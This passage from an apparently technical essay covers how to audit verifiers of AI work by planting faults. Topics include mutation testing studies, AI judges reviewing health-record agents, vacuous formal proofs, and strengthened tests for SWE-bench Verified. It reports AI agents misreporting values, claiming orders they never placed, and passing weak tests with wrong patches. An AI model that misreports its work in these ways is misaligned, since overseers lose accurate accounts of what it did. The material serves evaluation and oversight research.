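*Where Tests Fall Short* compares three ways of finding unchecked code on 30 Java classes. Between 5% and 39% of the statements the tests executed appeared to have no influence on an assertion, but the three methods mostly flagged different statements. An auditor should therefore treat flagged statements as places to look rather than confirmed gaps.

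Schuler and Zeller also deleted assertions at random to test how well each measure detects a weakened oracle. Removing 75% of the assertions lowered checked coverage by an average of 36% and the mutation score by 29%. Removing all of them necessarily reduced checked coverage to zero, but the tests still killed 54% as many mutants as before.

The mutation score of min fell to zero when its assertions were deleted, because none of its mutants could crash. Many mutants of larger programs do crash, and a test fails on a crash even if it asserts nothing. In the original test suites, crashes and other run-time errors accounted for 45% of the mutants killed. An auditor checking whether an oracle has weakened should therefore count the mutants killed by the oracle's own checks separately. Otherwise, crashes can keep the score fairly high even after most of the checks are removed.

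Checked coverage takes a lot of computation, as *State Field Coverage* (2025) notes, but it can still be faster than mutation testing. On one project, Schuler and Zeller needed about 82 minutes to compute checked coverage, compared with 20 hours for mutation testing.

### When the judge never sees the fault

Checked coverage has no direct equivalent for an AI judge, because nobody can trace a verdict back through the model as neatly as an assertion through a program. But an auditor can control the judge's input. If a fault doesn't change that input, the judge can't detect it, as happened with the reply-only judge at Mohammadi's support desk.

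Let V(r) be what the judge sees of an agent's run r, such as the final answer. Let p(v) be the probability that the judge flags a run when it sees v. For a clean parent r₀ and its mutant r₁, the expected paired discrimination is

p(V(r₁)) − p(V(r₀)).

If V(r₁) = V(r₀), the difference is zero. The judge's verdicts can vary, so it may flag only one of the two, but it is equally likely to be either one. This holds for every judge whose verdict depends only on what it sees, so a more capable model or a better prompt won't help. The judge needs other evidence, which it could get by looking up records itself. Those records then become part of what it sees.

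Ghafouri tested this argument on the agents working with health records. Their tasks included finding a test result and ordering potassium for a patient with a low level. Each mutant contained one of eight types of fault. If a fault changed a request for records, the simulated system answered the new request, so the mutant contained a real response.

As the argument predicts, judges that saw only the task and the final answer couldn't detect faults that left the answer unchanged. Seeing the agent's actions helped, but many actions look reasonable without the records. An order for potassium is a mistake if the patient's level is normal, but the order doesn't show the level. Discrimination was therefore much higher when the judges also saw the system's responses. Harmless edits made little difference to the verdicts.

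Showing judges the agent's stated reasoning didn't improve discrimination overall. When judges had the records and the same instructions, their discrimination on faults that left the answer unchanged was 0.81 with or without the reasoning. For values that the agent misreported, seeing the reasoning lowered discrimination by 0.18, to 0.45. Ghafouri doesn't establish why, but the reasoning may sometimes have repeated the false value and made it seem better supported.

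Some judges saw the fault and accepted the run anyway. Ghafouri read 40 explanations of verdicts that had wrongly called a run safe, and nine of them acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record. In those nine cases the first three conditions held and the fourth failed, so more evidence wouldn't have helped. Telling the judge that such a contradiction is grounds for rejection may not help much either. In Ghafouri's study, changing the instructions while keeping the evidence the same altered discrimination by at most 0.10. Explicit instructions did make a difference in Mubric, where the judge penalised a wrong multiplication only after the rubric mentioned intermediate calculations.

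Ghafouri also compared the judges with two automatic checks. The benchmark's grader checks answers against reference answers and applies rules to the orders an agent submits. A separate rule checker examines the steps, for example to confirm that the agent looked up a laboratory result before acting on it. The table gives the share of faults each one detected when the judges saw the complete run.

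| Planted fault | Benchmark's grader | Rule checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the wrong patient's record | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Orders ten times too much or too little | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Uses the wrong unit | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Ignores a laboratory result | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Skips a required laboratory check | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Misreports a value | 100% | 70% | 35% |
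| Reports an order it never placed | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Uses the wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All faults | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The grader accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. It checks only the answer and the order, and neither had changed, so the argument about unchanged inputs applies to it too. It detected every fault of the other seven types, but only because someone had already worked out the right outcome for every task. The rule checker and the majority vote of the judges don't need those outcomes, and together they detected 97% of the faults.

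The table favors both automatic checks over the judges in one way, because Ghafouri used only clean parents that both checks had accepted. This ruled out false alarms on those parents by the checks, but not by the judges.

Agents in this study also occasionally skipped checks when no one had planted the fault. The rule checker flagged nine of 587 unmodified runs that the grader had accepted. In each, the agent was right not to place an order but had never looked up the laboratory result that would have justified the decision.

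### Proofs that hold for the wrong reason

Formal proofs don't necessarily avoid these problems, even though they cover every case instead of a few tests. In formal verification, engineers state a property that a design should have, and a tool tries to prove that the design always has it, sometimes only up to a fixed number of steps. But a design can satisfy a property for trivial reasons.

Suppose a chip's controller must grant every request for memory access within three clock cycles. An engineer states this as a property, but also adds an assumption that accidentally rules out requests. The tool proves the property because there are no requests to go unanswered. Engineers call this a vacuous pass. The decoder test that checked an error's type only when an error occurred had the same flaw.

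To detect a vacuous pass, you can use the tool to check whether a request can ever occur, or you can mutate the design, for example by removing the part that grants requests. If the tool still proves the property after the mutation, the property doesn't depend on that part. Mutation can also expose properties that are too weak without being vacuous. For example, if the property required only that every request receive some reply, a controller that refused every request would satisfy it.

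*Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis, 2026) describes a system that used mutation to test properties a language model had written for chip designs. In each round, the system planted 20 faults in the design and ran the verification tool on every mutant. If the properties detected fewer than 85% of the valid mutants, the model received the survivors and tried to strengthen the properties.

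Six of the seven designs ended with scores between 90% and 100%. But four of them reached their best score in the first round, so they provide no evidence that feeding back the survivors helps. The seventh design, a memory controller, reached only 36.8% after four rounds. According to Krishnamurthy and colleagues, some of its mutants changed the timing without causing a visible failure within the number of cycles the tool examined. In other designs, some surviving mutants changed delays that the tool ignores or code that was switched off.

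A low score therefore doesn't prove that the properties are weak. But the auditor can't dismiss a mutant as equivalent just because it causes no failure within the cycles examined, since it may still cause one later. A high score can also mislead, because the language model saw the design when it wrote the properties. If the design already contained a mistake, the model may have written a property that requires it. The properties could then score well by detecting changes to a design that is itself wrong.

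The same questions arise when an AI system writes a machine-checked proof. Suppose it writes a program to sort a list of numbers and proves that the output is always in ascending order. The proof may be valid, but a program that always returns an empty list also satisfies that statement. The statement needs to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, too. If the AI system wrote the statement as well as the proof, somebody still has to compare the statement with what the user wanted.

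An auditor can find some of these gaps without reading the proof. The auditor can check whether the specification rejects a wrong result, such as an empty list for the input 2, 1. If a theorem applies only under certain conditions, the auditor can also ask for an example that meets them all. If the conditions contradict each other, no such example exists, and the theorem is true but applies to no actual case.

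Mutating the program and rechecking the old proof is less reliable. The proof checker may reject the proof merely because it refers to code that has changed, even though the statement is still true of the mutant. The auditor can count the mutant as killed only after finding an input for which it violates the statement, and as a survivor only after finding a new proof that the statement holds for it. If the auditor finds neither, the result is unknown.

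## Whether the score predicts detection of real faults

An auditor who knows why a mutant survived can repair the verifier to catch that mutant. Whether the repair also helps against real errors depends on how well mutant detection predicts the detection of faults that nobody planted. Software engineers have argued about this for two decades, partly because they have measured different things.

### Mutants, real faults and faults planted by hand

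*Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared mutants with other faults in eight C programs. Only one program, Space, had real faults. The European Space Agency developed it, and its 38 known faults were found during testing and use. The other seven programs were much smaller, and people had planted their faults by hand, trying to make them realistic. For each program, Andrews and colleagues drew 5,000 random suites of 100 tests and compared the share of mutants each suite killed with the share of faults it detected.

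On Space, the average suite killed 75% of the mutants and detected 77% of the real faults. On the other seven programs, the suites' detection rate was 6 to 34 percentage points lower for hand-planted faults than for mutants. Andrews and colleagues concluded that mutants resemble real faults and that hand-planted faults are harder to detect than either.

The second conclusion needs care because the people who prepared the hand-planted faults discarded about 38% of them because too many tests detected them, and another 18% because too few did. An auditor who drops every planted error that all the judges catch would make the remaining set unrealistically hard in the same way.

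Similar averages also don't show that the suites that kill the most mutants find the most real faults. Just, Jalali and colleagues noted in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014) that Namin and Kakarla had studied Space again with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation. Space is a single program with 38 faults, which is too small a sample to settle the question.

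Just and colleagues collected 357 faults that developers had fixed in five open-source Java programs. For each fault, they compared two almost identical test suites. One missed the fault, and the other caught it because of a single test that the developers had added or strengthened. If mutants are a good substitute for real faults, the suite that catches the fault should also kill more mutants.

The mutation score rose in 362 of 480 comparisons (some faults had several tests that exposed them), whereas coverage rose in only 222. The mutation score also rose in 153 of the 258 comparisons where coverage stayed the same. Of the real faults, 73% were coupled to at least one mutant, meaning that a test that exposed the fault also killed a mutant the earlier tests had missed.

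Just and colleagues then examined the 95 faults that were not coupled to any mutant.

| Why no mutant matched | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An existing operator was too limited | 25 | Finds the first full stop in a name instead of the last |
| Nobody had written a suitable operator | 7 | Forgets to convert special characters before displaying text |
| No obvious operator would work | 63 | Uses the wrong algorithm |

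Of the 63 faults in the last row, 37 required developers to change or simplify an algorithm, and seven required them to delete code that should not have been there. Others came from calling a related but wrong function or from the limits of computer arithmetic. One program tested whether u × v equalled zero when it should have tested whether u or v did. If both numbers are tiny, their product can be too small for the computer to represent, so it becomes zero even though neither number is zero.

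Mistakes in choosing the algorithm matter most for AI systems, because coding agents make them too. In the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment, for example, coding agents calculated the wrong circle.

The number of faults that count as coupled also depends on how strictly coupling is defined. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* counts a mutant as coupled only if it fails exactly the same tests as the real fault, and for the same reasons. Gay and Salahirad inserted 32,002 mutants in the lines that developers had changed to fix 144 Java faults. Only 9.92% of the mutants met the strict definition, but 74 of the 144 faults had at least one mutant that did.

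Some operators did much better than others. Reversing a condition, for example, often produced a mutant that behaved somewhat like the real fault, whereas replacing one arithmetic operator with another had no predictable relationship to the fault. Gay and Salahirad calculated that keeping only the operators with at least a middling record would have removed 81% of the mutants. They chose and judged the operators on the same faults, so the same selection may lose more of the useful mutants on new programs. An auditor of AI work could still apply the idea by keeping a record of real errors and favouring the kinds of planted error that have resembled them.

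### The dispute over suite size

A large test suite usually covers more code, kills more mutants and detects more faults than a small one. Coverage and the mutation score could therefore both correlate with fault detection even if neither helped predict it once the number of tests was known.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tested this for coverage. They drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' tests for five Java programs, in fixed sizes from 3 to 3,000 tests. They ranked the suites by coverage and by the number of mutants killed, then compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 if they are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

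When Inozemtseva and Holmes pooled suites of all sizes, the correlations ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. When they compared only suites of the same size, the correlations fell for every program, but by very different amounts. They dropped to essentially zero for Joda Time and stayed between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI. More demanding kinds of coverage were no better than the share of statements executed. The researchers concluded that low coverage can point to undertested code, but that teams shouldn't treat high coverage as a quality target.

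Their study provides no direct evidence about real faults, because it used mutants to measure success. It also compared suites for the same program. A study of 250 Java projects by Gopinath and colleagues, presented at the same conference, found a strong correlation between coverage and mutants killed across projects, and adding size to the model didn't improve it. Coverage may therefore be useful for distinguishing well-tested projects from poorly tested ones, but of little use for judging which of two equally large suites for one project is better.

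In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) ran the same test on the mutation score, this time with real faults. They used 231 of the Java faults from Just and colleagues' collection and 68 faults in C programs. For each fault, they pooled developers' tests with automatically generated ones, then drew 10,000 random suites at each of 20 sizes. When suite size varied, most correlations between the mutation score and detection of the fault were between 0.35 and 0.75. When size was fixed, they dropped to roughly 0.05 to 0.20.

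Part of the explanation was that most mutants were unrelated to the fault in question. Papadakis and colleagues measured similarity with the Ochiai coefficient, which compares the tests that fail on a mutant with those that fail on the real fault. Only about 1% of the mutants scored above 0.5, but for half of the faults, the most similar mutant scored at least 0.9. There was usually a mutant that resembled the fault well, but it had little effect on the overall score because the score also counted hundreds of irrelevant mutants.

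In the same study, mutation scores could still help to pick out better suites, even though they correlated only weakly with detection. Papadakis and colleagues compared the 10% of suites with the highest mutation scores at each size with all the suites of that size. Where the difference was statistically significant, the top suites were more likely to detect the fault, by an average of 11 percentage points for the Java faults and 46 points for the C faults. There was no significant gain for 93 of the 231 Java faults and 9 of the 68 C faults.

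### Why fixing the size can hide a relationship

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, argued that the low correlations were largely a product of the method. A suite either detects a given fault or doesn't, whereas its mutation score can take many values. The correlation between a yes-or-no result and a normally distributed score can't reach 1. If a share p of the suites detect the fault, its maximum is

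r = e^(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p)),

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. The maximum is about 0.80 when half the suites detect the fault and 0.58 when 90% do. It keeps falling as p approaches 1, because hardly any suites are left that miss the fault.

This happens easily. For Closure-100, one of the Java faults, 23 of the 6,068 tests in the pool detect the fault. A random suite with 10% of the tests has about a 90% chance of missing any given one of the 23, so its chance of missing all of them is about 0.9²³, or 9%. Because the other 91% of suites detect the fault, the correlation between mutation score and detection can't exceed 0.56, however informative the score is. The actual correlation was 0.31, which looks less weak against a maximum of 0.56 than against 1.

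Chen and colleagues compared this fault with three others.

| Fault | Tests that detect it | Correlation, suites with 5% of the tests | Correlation, suites with 20% of the tests | Correlation, sizes from 0 to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart-24 | 1,998 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Math-6 | 152 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Closure-100 | 23 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Lang-51 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.39 |

So many tests detect Chart-24 that almost every suite of a fixed size catches it, which leaves almost no difference between suites for the score to predict. Only one test detects Lang-51, and for that fault, fixing the size made the correlation stronger. If the correlation came only from suite size, fixing the size should have weakened it for all four faults.

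This ceiling probably also accounts for some of the Java faults on which high-scoring suites had no advantage. If 99% of random suites already detect a fault, the best suites can improve on that rate by at most one percentage point. The ceiling doesn't apply to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who counted the mutants each suite killed instead of recording only whether it detected a fault.

A second objection does apply to them. Chen and colleagues point out that developers write tests to check some behaviour, not to reach a set number. With min, for example, the surviving mutant "always return a" prompts the tester to add a second test, which makes the suite both larger and better. Size is then part of how mutation testing works, so holding it fixed removes some of the benefit the study was meant to measure. But the data are equally compatible with size being the real cause, and a correlation can't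 show which explanation is right.

The worry about size still matters in practice, because mutation testing is unnecessary if the same number of tests chosen at random would find as many faults.

### Choosing tests by coverage, by mutants or at random

Chen and colleagues addressed that worry with a simulation. For each of the 231 Java faults, they drew developer-written tests in random order. In one version they kept a test only if it covered something new, and in another only if it killed a new mutant. After each addition they checked whether the suite detected the real fault and compared the suite with a random one of the same size. They repeated the procedure 100 times for each fault.

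Choosing tests by coverage and choosing them by mutants both beat random selection. Choosing by coverage worked at least as well as choosing by mutants until coverage reached its maximum, which happened much sooner than it did for the mutation score. Choosing by coverage first and then switching to mutants gave the highest probability of detecting the fault at every suite size. When Chen and colleagues instead reduced existing suites, most of the reduced suites that still killed every mutant kept their ability to detect the fault, while those that only preserved coverage lost a substantial part of it.

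The simulation counts every test as the same amount of work, although one test may run a few instructions and another several million. It also uses tests that developers had already written, including at least one that detects the fault, whereas a tester with a surviving mutant has to think of a new test.

The same order applies fairly naturally to an AI judge. An auditor can first check whether the judge sees each part of the work and has a criterion for it, which takes little effort, and then plant errors once the obvious gaps are closed. Comparisons between judges also need something like a fixed test suite size. A judge that reads a transcript five times may catch more planted and natural errors than one that reads it once, so a fair comparison gives both the same amount of computing or reviewing time.

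### Measuring how well a mutant stands in for a fault

Because most mutants are irrelevant to any one fault, Chen and colleagues proposed a measure that looks for the best stand-in. The probabilistic coupling of a mutant g to a real fault f is the probability that a test detects f, given that it kills g:

P(test detects f | test kills g).

For a fixed set of tests, this is the fraction of tests killing the mutant that also expose the fault.

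Suppose the real fault in min is that it always returns 1, and four tests are available. A cross marks each test that fails.

| Version of min | min(1, 2) = 1 | min(2, 1) = 1 | min(5, 3) = 3 | min(2, 2) = 2 | Coupling to the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real fault: always return 1 | | | × | × | |
| Mutant: always return b | × | | | | 0/1 = 0 |
| Mutant: a > b | × | × | × | | 1/3 |
| Mutant: always return a | | × | × | | 1/2 |
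| Mutant: return 1 instead of b | | | × | × | 2/2 = 1 |

With only the first three mutants, the highest coupling is 1/2. A tester could kill all three with the tests min(1, 2) = 1 and min(2, 1) = 1 and miss the fault. Replacing the second test with min(5, 3) = 3 would still kill all three and would also catch the fault. If the tester picks between these two test sets at random, the chance of catching the fault is 1/2. Adding the fourth mutant raises the highest coupling to 1, because every test that kills this mutant also exposes the fault.

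Chen and colleagues use the highest coupling of any mutant to each fault, since the other mutants may represent faults that nobody has found yet. Across the 231 faults, this maximum was a good approximation of how often suites that fully met each criterion detected the fault, and it required no simulation. However, a mutant that only one test kills must have a coupling of either 0 or 1, so the maximum over a large set of mutants can be high partly by luck.

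The same calculation can be applied to an AI verifier. Instead of software tests, the columns could be rubric criteria or judges given different instructions, and the real fault could be an error that an expert found in a model's answer. If four judges flag a planted error and three of those also flag the real one, the coupling is 3/4. An auditor with a small set of real errors could use the coupling to decide which planted errors to keep.

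### Bugs that came to light later

The studies so far relied on faults that developers had already found, fixed and written a test for. In *Can Testedness be Effectively Measured?*, Ahmed, Gopinath and colleagues instead measured the coverage and mutation score of each statement, block, method and class in 49 Java projects as of 1 December 2014, then counted the bug fixes each one later received. If the measures are valid, code that scores higher should need fewer fixes.

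Code with a higher mutation score was less likely to need fixing later, but the relationship was very weak, with correlations between −0.12 and −0.16. Coverage predicted later fixes no better.

Coarser comparisons were more useful. Statements that no test covered later received an average of 1.20 fixes, compared with 0.68 for covered statements. Code with a mutation score of at least 75% needed about half as many fixes per statement as code below that level. Ahmed and colleagues warn researchers against treating a difference of a few percentage points as proof that one testing method is better than another.

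The study used a program to identify which commits (recorded changes to the code) were bug fixes, but in a trial the program recognised only 43% of the fixes. Bugs in rarely used code may also go unreported, which would make poorly tested code look better than it is.

Google has studied the question in daily practice. Its engineers see surviving mutants during code review, in lines that their tests already cover. This arrangement is close to the one that did best in Chen and colleagues' simulation. *Does Mutation Testing Improve Testing Practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) analysed almost 15 million mutants and found that developers who saw mutants wrote more tests over time.

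They also checked whether mutation testing would have given a warning when each of about 1,500 high-priority bugs entered the code. For about 70% of them, it would have reported a surviving mutant that the tests written for the fix later killed. This is close to the 73% that Just and colleagues found in open-source programs, although the two studies used different code and procedures. Mutation testing would not necessarily have prevented 70% of the bugs, because a developer might have ignored the mutant or killed it with a test that missed the bug.

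### Planted and natural errors in AI work

There is much less evidence on whether an AI judge that catches planted errors also catches natural ones. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt, in which OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one as if they had just discovered it, which gave the researchers known answers for training and testing the critic.

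They also tested critics on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made by itself and earlier reviewers had noticed. People preferred the models' critiques of this code to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. Training on planted bugs therefore seems to have carried over to natural ones. But the 63% figure measures preference rather than detection, and the critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. Because people had already found every natural bug in the test, it couldn't show how well the critics detect bugs that human reviewers had missed. CriticGPT belonged to the GPT-4 generation, so its results are weak evidence of how well current models review code.

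*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of five datasets that doesn't rely only on planted errors. It covers medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Each dataset contains long solutions that experts have either confirmed as correct or marked with specific errors. An auditor can therefore check whether a judge objects to the actual mistake, and can measure false alarms on the correct solutions. Models varied widely in how well they found the flaws, and on some tasks experts did better than the best model tested. The annotations don't include errors that the experts overlooked.

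Neither project compares planted and natural errors of the same kind under the same judge. Mohammadi's simulated support desk comes closer: its step-checking judge caught 88% of the planted early stops, but only 6 of the 13 that a model made by itself. If the two kinds were equally easy to catch, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 0.3% of the time. With so few natural stops, the true rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 75%. The planted stops also came from a fixed script, while the natural ones came from a language model that may have ended its runs in less obvious ways. Even so, an operator who relied on the planted errors would have expected the judge to catch 11 or 12 of the 13 natural stops.

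Mubric offers some contrary evidence. Revising rubrics against planted defects made them slightly better at ranking answers without planted defects, but only when the operators came from real defects. This agrees with the software studies, in which a small number of relevant mutants accounted for most of the effect.

An auditor would need many more natural errors to repeat Mohammadi's comparison with useful precision. Estimating a detection rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 errors. If 5% of an agent's runs are faulty, finding that many means checking about 2,000 runs thoroughly. The auditor can't use the judge under audit to choose these runs, because the sample would then leave out the errors that the judge misses. Natural errors are easier to get from coding benchmarks, where researchers have already found incorrect patches that the benchmarks' tests had accepted.

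### High, low and rising scores

A high mutation score is good evidence that a verifier catches the kinds of faults in the set. How much it shows about other faults depends on whether anyone has compared the faults in the set with natural ones. In Just and colleagues' study, for 17% of the real faults, no obvious mutation operator could have produced a matching mutant. Killing every mutant gives no particular reason to expect that tests will catch those faults. Such faults may also make up a larger share of AI systems' mistakes than of the mistakes made by the developers of the study's five mature Java programs.

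A low score often supports a firmer conclusion, especially when the auditor knows why the mutants survived. For example, Ghafouri's benchmark grader could not detect a skipped laboratory check, so it accepted such runs whether the fault was planted or the agent's own. An auditor could expect that without a correlation study. A low score is less conclusive if the judge saw the evidence and misjudged it, because a natural error may look more or less suspicious than the planted one.

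A low overall score can still be a false alarm. The surviving faults may be ones that nobody cares about, or the auditor may have discarded the easy faults, as the people who prepared the hand-planted faults for the C programs did. Someone has to examine the survivors before a low score can justify distrust.

The size of a rise in mutation score is hard to interpret. In the comparisons where coverage stayed the same, the test that exposed a real fault killed only two additional mutants on average. Just and colleagues had about 640 mutants per fault, so a test suite could start catching an important bug while its score rose by only 0.3 percentage points. A larger rise might come entirely from mutants in code that never fails.

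Ranking verifiers by their scores is similarly unreliable when the scores are close. Just and colleagues also compared automatically generated suites that detected a fault with suites that missed it, using only mutants in code that both suites ran. The suite that detected the fault had the higher score with an average probability of 0.66 to 0.81, depending on the program, counting ties as half. Choosing the suite with the higher score would therefore have picked the wrong one roughly a fifth to a third of the time. To judge whether a change has improved a verifier, an auditor will learn more from which mutants it newly catches, and whether any of them resemble errors that have actually occurred, than from the change in its score.

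## A worked case: the tests behind SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that AI developers long used as a standard measure of how well coding agents do real software work. Its verifier consists of ordinary test suites, which several research groups have audited, some using planted faults. Many agents' patches (proposed code changes) for the same tasks are public, so the researchers could also check whether tests written to catch planted faults catch the agents' own mistakes.

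### How the benchmark decides that a problem is fixed

Each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects, where someone reported a problem and a developer fixed it with a code change that also added or edited tests. The agent receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes its own patch. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that the patch must pass two groups of tests, neither of which the agent sees. The first group fails on the old code and passes with the developer's fix, so it should show that the problem is gone. The second group passes both before and after the fix, so it should show that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

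OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software developers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, SWE-bench. The reviewers screened out tasks whose tests were too specific or whose descriptions left out too much, since both problems make agents look worse than they are. These criteria didn't cover tests that accept wrong patches, so a task with weak tests could easily have stayed in the set.

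*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a weak test from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to make Django pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, a named setting that programs can read. Python accepts only text as the value of such a setting, so the developer's fix, which serves as the benchmark's reference, first converts the password to text. That way, a password stored as the number 123456 also works. But the test tries only the password "secret", which is already text. Agents submitted 25 patches that leave out the conversion, and all of them passed until the researchers added a test with a password that wasn't text.

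Coverage can't reveal this gap, because the test runs the faulty line. With a text password, that line produces the same value with or without the conversion, so the fault never infects the program's state. To catch the fault, the test needs a new input in which the password isn't text.

Some wrong patches pass simply because the benchmark runs only the test files that the developer changed along with the fix, not the rest of the project's tests. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all the available tests on the patches that the benchmark had accepted from three agents. They found that 7.8% of these patches failed, so an auditor could have caught those without writing new tests.

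### SWE-ABS, step by step

SWE-ABS, which Yu and colleagues released in March 2026, strengthens the tests for each task in six steps:

1. A language model, GPT-5, reads the problem report, the reference fix and the original tests, and writes additional tests.
2. The model looks for tests that only the reference fix could pass, and loosens them. One test, for example, required the exact wording of an error message. The looser version checks that the message mentions the expected column and the column actually found.
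3. A program works out which lines affect the changed lines or depend on them, within the same function or class. The model then writes tests for any of those lines that no test has run.
4. The model makes up to two mutants by altering the reference fix so that it is subtly wrong but still passes the original tests.
5. Three models vote on whether each mutant concerns the reported problem, and on whether it is equivalent to the reference fix.
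6. If a wrong mutant also passes the tests from the first three steps, the model adds a test that the reference passes and the mutant fails. If an equivalent mutant fails those tests, the model loosens whichever test rejected it.

For example, in one task a program for reading astronomical data had to recognise the word NO, which marks a missing value, in any mix of upper and lower case. The mutant recognises "NO" and "no" but not "No". The original tests used only the first two, so the mutant passes them.

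The vote on equivalence agreed with human labels for 98 of 100 mutants. The last step is also unusual because it uses equivalent mutants to check for false alarms. But the quality of that check depends on how varied those mutants are. The example in Yu and colleagues' paper is a copy of the reference fix with a comment missing. Such a copy will pass any reliable test that the reference passes, however strict.

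Yu and colleagues reran 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents as of December 2025, all of which the original tests had accepted. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). On 251 of the 500 tasks (50.2%), at least one accepted patch now failed. The top agent's score dropped from 78.80% to 62.20%, which put it in fifth place, and all 30 agents changed rank.

Mutation accounts for only part of this.

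| Tests added | Tasks where an accepted patch now fails | Average drop in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests from the model's first attempt | 190 | 10.34 |
| Also tests for lines not yet run | 198 | 11.30 |
| Also tests prompted by mutants | 251 | 14.56 |

Most of the drop came from having a capable model write more tests. Targeting unexecuted lines added little, and the mutants then exposed weaknesses on another 53 tasks. Because the mutants came last, they could add only what the earlier steps had missed, so the table doesn't show how much they would have found alone. The pattern fits Chen and colleagues' simulation, in which mutants were most useful once increasing coverage no longer helped much.

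### Two other ways to find the gaps

Strengthening a coding benchmark after its release goes back at least to EvalPlus (2023), which added tests to short, self-contained programming exercises. It generated many more test inputs with a language model and by automatically changing existing inputs, and took the expected outputs from a reference solution. It mutated the inputs, not the programs. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that pass rates fell by 15% to 20% under the stronger tests.

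*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) brought this approach to SWE-bench. It uses a model to write new tests, then looks for tests on which an accepted patch and the reference fix give different results. Two of the researchers reviewed each difference. In one task, a function that fits a curve to data had to handle missing values. The original test had values missing from both inputs, x and y. When a value was missing only from x, one agent's patch stopped with an error.

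UTBoost found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with inadequate tests, and 92 wrong patches among the 584 that those tests had accepted. It also found that the program that reads the test logs had missed or misnamed some tests. Correcting that program exposed 79 wrongly accepted patches that an audit of the tests alone would have overlooked.

UTBoost compares accepted patches with the reference, so it can't check the tests for a task that no agent has passed, and it finds a gap only if some agent's wrong patch has passed because of it. Li and colleagues avoid this limitation with PROBE, a method from April 2026 that starts from mutants of the reference fix. Some mutants come from 32 classical mutation operators. A language model writes the rest after it is shown the existing tests and told to write a wrong patch that is likely to pass them.

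On 385 of the 500 tasks (77%), at least one mutant survived the original tests. The language model produced survivors on 380 tasks, and the mutation operators on only 50. The 77% counts tasks rather than mutants, and the language model's mutants were meant to evade the tests, so the figure isn't a mutation score. Some survivors may be equivalent mutants that the filters missed.

Li and colleagues examined a sample of 77 tasks to find out why the mutants had survived.

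| Reason | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few inputs | 43 | Tries only one of several security settings |
| A changed path that no test runs | 15 | Checks the custom behaviour but not the default |
| Weak assertions | 13 | Checks the contents of a result but not its type |
| Missing surroundings | 6 | Assumes that no password setting exists yet |

The last example comes from the same Django password task. The mutant failed if the environment variable already had a value, which is a different gap in the test from the one SWE-ABS found. Neither audit of this short test could show that it had found every gap.

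PROBE then generates tests that the reference passes and a surviving mutant fails. After filtering, 1,014 new tests remained, covering 211 tasks. On the other 174 tasks with survivors, PROBE produced no usable test, so it is unclear how many of those mutants were real faults. The new tests rejected 329 accepted patches from ten leading agents and lowered the agents' scores by 4.2 to 9.0 points. Two repetitions of the whole procedure rejected 353 and 312 patches.

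The measured improvement over UTBoost depends on how the comparison is run. The SWE-ABS paper reports a 25-fold improvement in the number of tasks exposed, crediting UTBoost with only 10 tasks and 105 patches among the 30 agents. But UTBoost's published tests came from GPT-4o, an older model. When Li and colleagues reran UTBoost with the newer model that PROBE uses, it rejected 129 patches from ten agents. Only 14 of these were among PROBE's 329, so the two methods mostly find different problems.

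PROBE and SWE-ABS also disagree about how far the scores should fall. Seven agents appear in both studies with the same original score.

| Agent | Original tests | With PROBE's tests | With SWE-ABS's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 72.4% | 62.2% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
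| ACoder | 76.4% | 69.0% | 61.8% |
| TRAE (earlier version) | 75.2% | 66.2% | 58.0% |
| Harness AI | 74.8% | 67.8% | 60.4% |

TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code stays ahead of the other six under PROBE's tests but comes third under SWE-ABS's. Either PROBE misses many wrong patches or SWE-ABS rejects many correct ones, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

### How many correct patches the new tests reject

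Some of the rejections are clearly right. In one task, an agent's patch to a documentation tool printed the Python expression A[()] as A[], which isn't valid Python. In another, the developer changed how escape() writes special characters and updated a second function that has to reverse the result. The agent changed only escape(), and the original tests never ran the two functions together.

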